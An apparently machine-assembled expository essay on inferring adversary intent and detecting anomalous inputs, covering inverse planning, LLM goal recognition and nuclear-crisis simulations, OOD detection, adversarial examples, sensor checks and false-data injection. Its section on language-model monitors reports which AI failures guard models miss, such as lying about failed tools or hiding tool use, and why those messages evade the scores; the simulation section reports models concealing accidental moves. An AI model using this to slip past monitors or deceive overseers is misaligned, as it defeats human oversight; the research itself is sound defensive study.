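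Petrov's argument has the same structure, but it counts against an intent. If the Americans had wanted to disarm the Soviet Union, launching five missiles would have been a terrible way to do it. Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. They showed 16 participants 99 short animations of an "alien" moving through a simple maze toward one of three marked goals. In some mazes, a wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to goal B. When the alien walked around the wall, participants rated B as less likely to be its goal, since an alien that wanted B would have used the gap.

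A version of inverse planning in which the alien could change its goal matched people's ratings with a correlation of 0.97, but a crude rule that used only the alien's latest move reached 0.96. Stronger evidence for inverse planning comes from trials in which the latest move was ambiguous but the whole path wasn't. In those trials, people used the earlier path, as inverse planning does. These results concern how people judge cartoon aliens with three labeled destinations, and they don't show whether people judge real adversaries accurately.

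Ramírez and Geffner's planning version has had harder tests, including a set of computer-intrusion problems with 15 possible goals. It always ranked the true goal first or tied for first. It narrowed the candidates to an average of 1.8 goals when given a tenth of the actions, and to one when given half. But the intruders were not trying to mislead anyone, and the method had the full list of goals from the start.

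### Using a language model to fill in the list

A handwritten list of goals can leave out the one that matters, which is the problem the reserve hypothesis was meant to address. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses a language model to write the list. The model also estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesized goal, and the method then applies Bayes' rule to these estimates with ordinary arithmetic.

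In their main test, a diner walks past a Mexican restaurant toward a Japanese one, finds it closed and goes back to a Chinese one. The sensible conclusion is that the diner likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. When the researchers asked the language model GPT-4o directly, it gave this ranking, one of 20 hypotheses, a probability of 1.2%. Asking it to reason step by step raised the figure to 11.9%, and the combined method reached 48.4%. When the Japanese restaurant was open but the diner still turned back, the combined method correctly gave the same ranking only 0.3%.

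The method did worse when the person it observed was mistaken about the world. On a benchmark about people searching an apartment for objects, it inferred the goal correctly in 67.5% of cases overall, compared with 74% for human participants and 34% for GPT-4 alone. When the searcher had a false belief, the method's score dropped to 46.6%, while human participants scored 76.7%. An attacker who is wrong about Soviet defenses would also be acting on a false belief.

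Other systems divide the work differently. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) translates a verbal description into a formal planning problem and has a conventional search program calculate the costs. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), a language model estimates the probability of each action given a goal and a belief, and the system chooses the hypothesis with the highest accumulated likelihood.

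In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can infer an agent's goal on their own, without Bayes' rule. They gave four models formal planning problems, a list of possible goals and between 10% and 100% of the agent's actions. They compared the models' answers with those of a symbolic method that counts how many of each goal's necessary steps the agent has already taken.

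| Method | True goal in the top set, 10% of actions seen | True goal in the top set, all actions seen |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic method | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 25% |

GPT-OSS's early lead is partly an effect of the scoring. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those tied for first place, and after seeing a tenth of the actions, GPT-OSS named 4.9 goals on average while the symbolic method named 1.3. GPT-4o's result is the most worrying for anyone who wants an intent model, because it began with a reasonable guess from general knowledge and didn't improve as it saw more evidence. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's strongest model when the researchers ran the test, did improve. But on the hardest problems, which had plans of about 50 steps, it still found the true goal only 54% of the time after seeing every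 action. The researchers deliberately excluded false observations, so every action the models saw had really happened.

### Attackers who break the assumptions

The argument from five missiles depends on what the attacker is like. The table changes only one part of the 1983 example, the probability that an attack would involve exactly five missiles.

| Assumption about attackers | Probability of exactly five | Probability of attack, ordinary shift | Probability of attack, crisis |
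|---|---|---|---|
| All-out strikes only | about 0.000002 | about 1 in 6 million | 0.02% |
| 5% limited strikes | 0.005 | 1 in 2,000 | 33% |
| One attack in five aims at the leadership | 0.024 | 1 in 420 | 71% |
| Every attacker imitates a false alarm | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 91% |

On an ordinary shift, a false alarm is the better explanation in every row. In a crisis, the answer ranges from an almost certain false alarm to an almost certain attack, depending on the row.

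An attacker could sensibly use a few missiles to kill the leaders who would order retaliation. The third row assumes that one attack in five has this aim and that such an attack uses exactly five missiles with probability 0.1. Under these assumptions, an attack is the more likely explanation in a crisis. A machine that considered only attacks meant to disarm the Soviet Union would correctly compute that such an attack was very unlikely to use five missiles, but it would be wrong to conclude that an attack of any kind was unlikely.

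**An irrational attacker.** β is meant to account for people who don't always choose well, but the result is very sensitive to its value. Suppose an attacker chooses between an all-out strike and a five-missile strike, and the all-out strike serves the goal better by 10 units. With β = 1, the attacker picks the five-missile strike once in 22,000 times, and with β = 0.5, once in 150. Nobody knows the right β for a nuclear attacker. Even in the mazes, the value that best fitted people's judgments varied, from 2 when they judged the alien's current goal to 0.5 when they looked back at an earlier one.

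Setting β to infinity is worse. Ramírez and Geffner's original method, in *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009), did this in effect by accepting only goals for which the observed actions were part of a best possible plan. In an example they gave later, an agent wanders a little on its way to its destination, and the original rule eliminates every goal, including the one the agent reaches. The rule "Nobody would start a war with five missiles" has the same flaw if it is applied strictly.

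A low β allows for random mistakes, but *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* points out that it doesn't cover systematic departures from rationality. An attacker convinced that five explosions would make Moscow surrender is planning quite well from a false belief. Baker and colleagues' maze models can't represent this because they assume the agent knows its surroundings. Five missiles might also be the only ones that launched in a mass attack that went wrong. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) deals with failures of this general kind by modeling agents that plan only partway, act and then plan again. Its program can infer a goal from actions that never achieve it.

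Suppose the Americans know that Soviet officers dismiss small salvos, and design an attack to look like a false alarm. The probability of seeing five missiles is then 0.1 whether the attack is real or the alarm is false. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the count doesn't change the odds of an attack, which stay at 1 to 100 on an ordinary shift and 10 to 1 in the crisis.

*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) describes a harmless use of the technique, in animating characters. The animator models how viewers infer goals from movements, then chooses movements that will lead them to infer the intended goal. An attacker can use the same method on a warning center.

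However, an attacker who has to look like a glitch can send only a few missiles and must give up the mass strike that could have disarmed the other side. The check therefore still rules out the worst attack, even when the enemy knows about it. The exception is an attacker who needs only a few missiles, such as one aiming at the leadership, because that attacker can imitate a glitch without weakening the attack.

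### How well language models forecast opponents

A language model that supplies the intent term should be able to predict what an adversary will do. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested this in a simulated nuclear crisis. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a nuclear-armed state, in 21 games against one another or copies of themselves. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

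Payne scored moves on a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender at −95 to strategic nuclear war at 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the options but not their scores. Their forecasts across all the games compare as follows.

| Model | Average error, in points | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
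| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

Payne calls the models generally accurate, but this is hard to judge because the options are unevenly spaced on the scale. Most of the nuclear options are 50 to 150 points apart, so an error of 85 points there is about one step. Lower on the scale, 85 points is more than the distance between a formal protest and a full-scale conventional assault. Large underestimates matter most for a warning system, and GPT-5.2 made them in about one of every nine forecasts.

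Some of these errors came just before a major nuclear escalation. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 had mostly threatened more than it did for 18 turns. On turn 19, Gemini cited that record and forecast an all-out conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes. In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's habit of making empty threats "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", yet still predicted only a threat. Payne counts this as a failure to account for a danger the model had already recognized. The second case is weaker evidence than the first, because GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, and the simulation's random accidents turned it into nuclear war.

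Those accidents are the closest the games come to a sensor fault. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more aggressive one, and only that model was informed. This happened on 46 turns. Payne reports that opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression and that no model ever told its opponent that a move had been unintended. He supports the claim about opponents with quotations from the models' reasoning, which illustrate the error but don't show how often it occurred. If the error was common, the models were overlooking the possibility of an accident, which they should have given at least some weight.

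GPT-5.2 also tended to assume that its opponents thought as it did. When Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control, although it was deliberate. An observer who can imagine only its own strategy will see a rival's strange action as a mistake, and an officer judging a small salvo could make the same error.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models answer the same prompt consistently. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, in which a model advises a state and chooses from fixed options. The researchers gave eight models every version of each scenario five times, shuffling the options each time. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1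 Pro. On 24% of the escalation prompts, the same model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others.

This inconsistency is a problem for anyone who wants to ask a model once and act on the reply. It is less clearly a problem for an intent model, which is supposed to assign probabilities to several possible actions. A model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give that answer in all five runs on about 44% of prompts, and a real adversary may be no more predictable than that. An analyst could ask the question many times and use the frequencies of the answers as probabilities. But the benchmark's questions are about what a state should do, which can differ from what it would do, and there are no correct answers against which to check the frequencies.

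The answers also depend on which state the model is advising. Averaged over the eight models, the share of nuclear answers was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States in otherwise identical situations. An intent model ought to treat different adversaries differently, and some of this gap may reflect real doctrine. In a sample of the models' explanations, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The gap may equally come from how often each country appears as a villain in the training data. Jensen and colleagues say they can't tell from their design which explanation is right. A threefold difference in the intent term would change the odds of an attack threefold.

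Neither study tests false warnings. In one of Payne's scenarios, the players are told that intelligence shows an enemy strike is imminent. In one game with this scenario, Claude held back, replying that the intelligence had significant gaps. In another, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack on turn 4. But the players had no sensor readings to examine, and they were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. The benchmark's fixed options don't include asking for more information, which a duty officer with a doubtful alarm would want to do first.

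## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A system needs a list of scenarios to compare them, and many learned systems don't have one. An image classifier, for example, has only its training examples. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to flag an input simply because it is unlike those examples. They call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, meaning the detection of inputs from a different source than the training data.

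Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish two ways that inputs can differ from the training data. In a covariate shift, the training labels still apply but the data look different, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. In a semantic shift, none of the labels fits, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of an airplane. Users usually want a system to handle images from the new scanner and to flag the airplane.

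### Three kinds of score

A neural classifier first turns an image into a list of numbers called features, then turns the features into one number per class, called the logit z. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials.

The simplest OOD score is the classifier's confidence, the *maximum softmax probability*:

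s(x) = max over k of exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Low softmax confidence is treated as a sign that the input is unlike the training data. The *energy score* uses the same logits but skips softmax's division. It is log Σ exp(z_j), where z_j is the logit for class j and the sign is set so that a higher score means a more familiar input. Suppose one image gets logits of 5 for cat and 1 for dog, and another gets 2 for cat and −2 for dog. Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so it classifies both images as cats with 98.2% confidence. The energy scores are 5.02 and 2.02, because the second image produced weaker evidence for both classes.

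A second family measures distance in the space of features. The *Mahalanobis distance* compares the features e(x) with the average features μ_c of each class:

s(x) = −min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Dividing by it measures distance relative to the data's spread. If pictures of cats have a standard deviation of 10 on one feature and 1 on another, a difference of 10 from the mean adds 1 to the squared distance on the first feature and 100 on the second.

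The third family of methods trains a generative model instead of a classifier. This is a network that learns the probability density p(x) of the training data and can produce new examples. These methods score each input x by log p(x) and treat low-scoring inputs as unlike the training data. This resembles the predictive checks described earlier, applied to one input at a time.

Researchers usually set a detector's threshold by scoring familiar data held back from training and choosing the value that flags a small share of it, such as 1% or 5%. This fixes the false alarm rate, but the share of foreign inputs flagged depends on which ones turn up. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen familiar input as more familiar than a randomly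 chosen foreign one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector ranks most such pairs the wrong way round.

A detector with a good AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one input in 1,000 is foreign, and the detector catches 90% of those while flagging 1% of familiar inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it will flag 90 foreign ones and 999 familiar ones.

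### Foreign images with higher likelihood

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed that likelihood, which had seemed the most principled of these scores, can be higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. They trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored new CIFAR-10 pictures and photographs of house numbers. In bits per dimension, where lower means likelier, the new CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so the average gap is about 3,300 bits per picture. The model therefore gave a typical house number a density about 2^3300 times as high as that of a typical new CIFAR-10 picture.

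A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise rated handwritten digits as more likely than clothing (1.83 against 2.96, where lower means more likely). The reverse did not happen when a model trained on house numbers was shown animals and vehicles. The effect also appeared in two other types of generative model, and *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) later found it in diffusion models, the type behind many image generators.

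Part of the explanation is that simple images get high likelihoods almost regardless of the training data. Dauncey and colleagues note that likelihood closely tracks how well an ordinary compression program can shrink the image, and that single-color images get the highest likelihoods. The effect also occurs without deep networks. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020), likelihood under a modern neural model separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.16, and a plain multivariate bell curve did worse, at 0.02.

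### The most probable image never appears

The models in these experiments assign high likelihood to images of house numbers but don't generate such images. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) pointed to a peculiarity of high-dimensional probability that could explain this.

A model could make pictures by starting with uniform gray and adding independent bell-curve noise, with a standard deviation of 1, to each of the picture's 3,072 numbers. The most probable picture is the uniform gray one, because zero is the most probable value of every noise term, but the model will practically never produce it. The squared distance of a sample from the gray picture is the sum of 3,072 squared noise terms, which average 1 each, so the distance is close to √3,072, or about 55. Nearly all samples lie at a distance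 between 53 and 58. The density is highest at the gray picture, but the region near it has so little volume that it contains almost none of the probability.

In d dimensions, the samples form a thin shell at a distance of about √d, and this shell is an example of a *typical set*. A likelihood threshold would rate the gray picture as the most familiar input possible. A typicality test flags it, because its likelihood is suspiciously high:

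S(x) = |log p(x) − H|

H is the average log-likelihood of familiar data held back from training. (In information theory, H usually stands for entropy, which has the opposite sign.) Inputs count as foreign if S is large in either direction. To set the threshold, Nalisnick and colleagues repeatedly resampled the held-back data, computed S for each sample and chose a value that only 1% of the results exceeded.

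This helps with some inputs but not others. When Wang and colleagues ran a two-sided test of this kind, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.16 to 0.69, but for photographs of faces, which plain likelihood had handled fairly well, it fell from 0.88 to 0.77. The test also uses only an input's likelihood. In the gray-picture example, a checkerboard whose squares are one standard deviation lighter or darker than gray lies exactly √d from the center. It therefore passes the test, even though random noise would almost never produce it.

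Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject this explanation. They argue that no number of samples from the CIFAR-10 distribution would include a house number, so the true density of a house number should be zero and the networks have estimated it badly. If they are right, better density models will eventually solve the problem.

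### A perfect model in different coordinates

Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh argue that better density models won't solve the problem of detecting inputs unlike the training data. A density is probability per unit of length, area or volume, so it depends on how the data are measured.

Suppose a machine cuts square tiles with sides of up to 1 meter, and the side length x has probability density 1.5√x. A tile with a 1-meter side has a density of 1.5, twice that of a tile with a 25-centimeter side. If we record the area instead, going from x to x² stretches the scale by a factor of 2x, so the density is divided by 2x. The large tile now has a density of 0.75 and the small one 1.5. The ranking has reversed, even though both records contain the same information and both densities are exactly right.

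The general rule for an invertible change of coordinates f is

p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |det J(x)|

where the determinant of J, the matrix of derivatives of f, measures how much f stretches space near x. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that under mild conditions some choice of f will produce any ranking of the inputs that one likes. In two or more dimensions, f can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality offers no protection, because it is computed from the same densities. The earlier missile example had the same weakness, since Box's p-value changed when the analyst replaced the count with its logarithm.

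The effect is large in practice. Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 pictures from the usual red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness. This changed the likelihoods by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension, depending on the picture. The gap in likelihood between CIFAR-10 and the house numbers was only 1.07 bits per dimension.

Le Lan and Dinh also doubt Zhang and colleagues' claim that the true density of a house number is zero, because adding even very faint Gaussian noise to the pictures makes every image possible in principle. That reply is a little formal, but experimental evidence also supports them. Li and colleagues started with a Gaussian model that fitted the features of familiar images well, then made it cruder step by step. Its detection of unfamiliar images improved at every step, whereas one would expect it to get worse if bad estimates were the whole problem.

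A ratio of two densities, p(x) / q(x), avoids the difficulty, because a change of coordinates divides both by the same factor. Here p is the density of familiar inputs and q is the density of foreign ones. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and foreign values follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The familiar density is the same at −1 and 1, so only the ratio distinguishes them. The familiar source is 55 times as likely as the foreign one to produce a value near −1, but the two are equally likely to produce a value near 1.

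This is the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule again, and it requires a choice of q. Wang and colleagues tested a method that uses a general-purpose image compressor as q. The method separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.86, but scored only 0.39 when the familiar data were a more varied set of photographs and CIFAR-10 was the unfamiliar set.

### The wrong question

Li and colleagues extend this criticism to detectors built on classifiers. Confidence scores measure whether the classifier can choose between its labels, and distance scores measure whether an input has unusual features. Neither directly measures whether the input came from a different source. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns the features that separate the two, and an image of an airplane may happen to have many of those features.

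In one experiment, researchers trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network classified the three training classes with 95% accuracy, but its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two almost entirely overlapped. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

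Confidence scores also fail when they are low on familiar inputs that are ambiguous. Many pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, show several objects, so a good classifier should have low confidence in any one label. Confidence-based scores distinguished such pictures from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of foreign images, on average across 14 networks.

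Some popular remedies have drawbacks. One remedy is to add a class for "anything else" and train it on examples. Li and colleagues did this for a network that recognized keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples. The network then rejected bottles and cans but failed to reject hamsters and mice. Another remedy is to train the network to be unsure about a large set of outliers. This improved detection on most of their tests, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects under altered conditions, which are the inputs a user would most like the system to handle.

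Detection improves slowly as networks get larger and train on more data. To estimate the best that any feature-based detector could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and foreign images, though a real detector never sees the foreign ones in training. Even with the features of ViT-G/14, a large vision model trained on internet-scale data, this classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard test. A nonlinear classifier might get more out of the same features, so they go too far in calling this error irreducible. A more serious problem is that real detectors did clearly worse than the linear classifier at every size, largely because they had no way to identify which features to use. Picking the best features for one foreign dataset made detection of others worse.

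### No detector for every foreign source

Designing better scores cannot eliminate all of these failures. Zhang and colleagues prove that for essentially any score computed from a single input, there is some foreign source whose inputs the score detects no better than guessing.

The proof relies on a score mapping many different inputs to the same number. A foreign source can produce only some of the inputs that share a score and still match how often each score occurs in familiar data. For example, if the score is log-probability and the familiar data are throws of a fair die, every throw gets the same score because each face has a probability of 1/6. A loaded die that always lands on four gets that score too, so no threshold can separate the two dice on one throw. Several throws in a row would reveal the loaded die, but a system that has to accept or reject each input as it arrives must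 decide after one. A different score could detect this die but would miss some other source.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection can be impossible to learn, however many examples the learner gets, even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Infinitely many shapes of the familiar region could fit the same examples, and unfamiliar inputs could lie in any of the gaps between those examples.

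The same paper contains the best defense of OOD detection. If foreign inputs always lie farther than some known distance τ from the familiar region, a learner can accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts a foreign input, because every training example lies in the familiar region and every foreign input is more than τ away from that region. As examples accumulate, the accepted areas fill the familiar region and the rate of false alarms falls toward zero. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors often do well in practice because real data have properties like this one. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) also proves several impossibility theorems and looks for conditions under which detection can succeed.

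Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, defend the field by narrowing its task. They accept that no detector is best against every foreign source, and propose to flag only inputs that lie outside the region the training data could have come from. Such inputs are foreign whatever their source. Under certain assumptions, GradPCA can guarantee that an individual input it flags is foreign, but an input it doesn't flag may still be foreign.

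Both replies seem right to me but incomplete. Under the theorem, some foreign source will defeat a given score, but a detector in use, such as a camera on a factory line, may never encounter that source. Still, τ has to be large enough in the features the detector uses, and a network can shrink that gap to nothing, as it did with the dogs it placed among the cats. Success on standard tests is also weak evidence that the gap is large enough. Wang and colleagues found that a simple statistic about how neighboring pixels vary together separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.95, so a detector can pass that test without representing what the pictures show.

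### Inputs built to pass

Assuming that a gap separates familiar inputs from foreign ones is especially unwise when someone is choosing the inputs. An *adversarial example* is an input that a network misclassifies even though it is very close to a natural one. Its maker keeps it close on purpose, so a rule that accepts everything near the training data will accept it too.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten proposed detectors and defeated all of them. Early designers had hoped that tampering would leave traces that natural images lack, but the properties they thought were intrinsic to adversarial examples turned out not to be. Many of the detectors failed even against an attacker who knew nothing about them.

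Florian Tramèr later gave a more general reason for pessimism in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021). Suppose a system labels clean inputs correctly and, for any input altered by up to some amount ε, either rejects it or still labels it correctly. Then one can build a classifier that never rejects anything and correctly labels inputs altered by up to ε/2. Given an altered input, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the system accepts, and returns the system's label for that input. The search always succeeds because the clean original is within range. Any input it finds is at most ε from the original, so the system must label it correctly.

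The search would take far too long to run, and the protection shrinks by half, hence the "nearly". Still, a robust detector would imply that a robust classifier exists, and researchers had turned to detection because robust classification was proving difficult. A claim to have solved detection therefore deserves about as much suspicion as a claim to have solved robust classification.

### Monitors for language models

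Companies that run language models often add a guard model, a second network that estimates whether each conversation is unsafe. Guard models learn from known failures, so they may miss new kinds. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether out-of-distribution (OOD) scores can help. Since existing guard models were trained on most known failures, the researchers trained their own on about 85,000 conversations that left out seven kinds of failure, then tested them on those seven.

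They added two OOD scores to the guard model's output. One was perplexity, which measures how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text, so it is a likelihood score for language. The other was the Mahalanobis distance, computed on the guard model's internal activations. The combined score is

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x)

The researchers set λ as high as they could without missing more of the familiar unsafe conversations. The threshold flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. These results are for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model.

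| Conversations | Flagged by guard alone | Flagged with both OOD scores |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
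| Familiar kinds of unsafe conversation | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Average of the eight rows above | 38.8% | 45.7% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 97.8% |

The average gain of 7 points, or about 8 on the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, is useful but very uneven. It comes almost entirely from four of the unfamiliar kinds, and the monitor still misses nearly all examples of the other three. In a related test with models from the Qwen2.5 family, the best combination using a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched or beat a guard model about 20 times as large that didn't use OOD scores.

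The Swahili conversations were machine translations of safe ones, and the monitor flagged almost all of them. The 1% false alarm rate therefore holds only for familiar traffic. If one conversation in 100 were harmless but as unfamiliar as these, the overall false alarm rate would roughly double. Feng and colleagues found that, with the Mahalanobis score alone, adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut false alarms on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6% without lowering the average detection rate. But someone first has to notice the flagged conversations and decide that they are harmless, and the next unfamiliar language or topic may need the same fix.

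The lies about tools are the most relevant result for a system that has to recognize false reports. In some of these conversations, a tool returns an error and the assistant tells the user that the task succeeded. The assistant's message looks ordinary because the training data contained many tool calls that really had succeeded. Perplexity hardly rises, because it is averaged over the whole conversation and only a few words are odd. The message contradicts the error a few lines earlier, which reveals the lie, but neither OOD score is designed to compare the two.

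A detector trained on earlier exercises would probably also have failed to flag the false attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in November 1979. A real attack that departed from the planners' script would have resembled the training data less than the false one did.

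## Checking sensors against each other and against physics

Officers identified the false attack warning of November 1979 by comparing NORAD's display with data from the satellites and radars that were supposed to feed it. Navigation and control systems make such comparisons automatically, often many times a minute. Their world model is usually a short set of equations for how a vehicle moves or how water flows through a pipe, which they use to predict each reading before it arrives.

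### The residual test

A navigation computer starts from a vehicle's last known position and speed, works out where the vehicle should be now, and predicts what the position sensor should report. It then subtracts the prediction from the actual report to get the *residual*. Residuals are rarely zero, because neither the prediction nor the sensor is exact, so the computer compares the squared residual with the variance it expects:

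score = (reading − prediction)² / expected variance

Suppose the prediction has a standard error of 6 meters and the sensor has one of 8 meters. The variances of independent errors add, so the residual has a variance of 36 + 64 = 100 and a standard error of 10 meters. If the next reading is 30 meters from the prediction, its score is 900 / 100 = 9. When the errors follow a bell curve, the score follows a chi-square distribution, and a working sensor exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time. A computer with its threshold at 6.63 would flag this reading but accept one 20 meters from the prediction, which scores 4.

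When several readings are checked at once, the score is a Mahalanobis distance from a new prediction instead of from the average of past data. So a ship in a harbor it has never visited passes the residual test if it could have sailed there since the last reading.

A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, run once a second, produces about 36 false alarms an hour. Designers can require a higher score, or several high scores in a row, before the system raises an alarm, but then it is more likely to miss real faults or detect them late.

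Slow changes are harder to catch than jumps because the prediction follows them. With the standard errors above, the computer moves its estimate 36% of the way toward each new reading. Suppose false signals move the reported position of a stationary vehicle 2 meters further at every reading. The estimate lags behind the readings, and the residual settles at about 5.6 meters, which adds only 0.31 to a typical score. After 100 readings, the estimated position is wrong by almost 200 meters.

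Averaging the residuals makes a steady drift easier to detect because random errors cancel out while the drift remains. Over the first 36 readings, the average residual would be about 5.3 meters with a standard error of 1.7, for a score of about 10. By then the position is off by nearly 70 meters, and a drift at half the speed would get roughly twice as far before averaging revealed it.

A neural network can supply the prediction in place of an equation, but the test also needs an accurate estimate of the network's uncertainty. If the residual's true standard error is 20 meters and the network's estimate implies 10, the test will reject about 20% of good readings. If the true standard error is 10 meters and the estimate implies 20, the 30-meter jump scores only 2.25 and passes.

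### What a spare satellite adds

A satellite-navigation receiver measures how long each satellite's signal took to arrive and converts the time into a distance. It solves for four unknowns: its three coordinates and the error of its own cheap clock. Four satellites give four equations, which normally have an exact solution even if one signal is badly wrong.

A fifth satellite lets the receiver check its measurements for consistency. The receiver can solve for its position with four satellites, predict the distance to the fifth and compare that with the measured distance. A large difference shows that something is wrong but not which satellite is faulty, because any four of the five measurements give an exact solution. With six satellites, the receiver can leave out each one in turn. If a single satellite is faulty, only the group of five that excludes it will agree.

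Engineers call this method receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). They designed it to detect accidental failures, such as a satellite clock error. It relies on the signals from the remaining satellites being correct.

### False readings that agree with one another

Suppose three meters measure the flow through the same pipe, each with a standard error of 1 liter per second, and all three read 70. Someone then adds 9 to one reading. The best estimate of the flow is now the average, 73, and the residuals are −3, −3 and +6. Their squares sum to 54, far above the 1% threshold of 9.21 for this case, so the test catches the change.

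If the intruder adds 9 to all three readings, each becomes 79, so the average is 79 and every residual is zero. The test compares the meters only with one another, so it can't detect an error they share.

Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter worked out the general form in 2009 for electric power grids. Grid operators measure power flows at many points and use them to estimate the state of the network. In the simplified linear version,

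z = Hx + e

where z is the list of readings, x the unknown state, e the measurement noise, and H a matrix that records how each reading depends on the state. An attacker who adds Hc to the readings, for any chosen c, shifts the estimated state from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is exactly the old one. In the pipe example, H is a column of three ones and c is 9.

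The attacker must know H and control enough meters. With m meters and n unknowns, an attacker who controls m − n + 1 meters can always make some undetectable change. For the pipe, that means controlling all three. A defender can prevent the attack by protecting enough meters to determine the whole state by themselves, because any false Hc would then have to change at least one protected reading. For the pipe, protecting one meter is enough.

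An attacker can also replay genuine data, which doesn't require H. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. It recorded readings from normal operation and played them back to the monitoring systems while it changed how the centrifuges ran. Old readings from a healthy plant are consistent with physics, so a consistency check does not detect the replay.

### Illusions for robots

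*Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents* (Medici, LaValle and Sakçak, 2025) formally defines when a false input passes as real. A robot has a model of the world and an internal state, such as an estimate of its position. The internal state is *plausible* if it fits at least one state of the world in the robot's model, and an *illusion* if it is plausible but doesn't correspond to reality.

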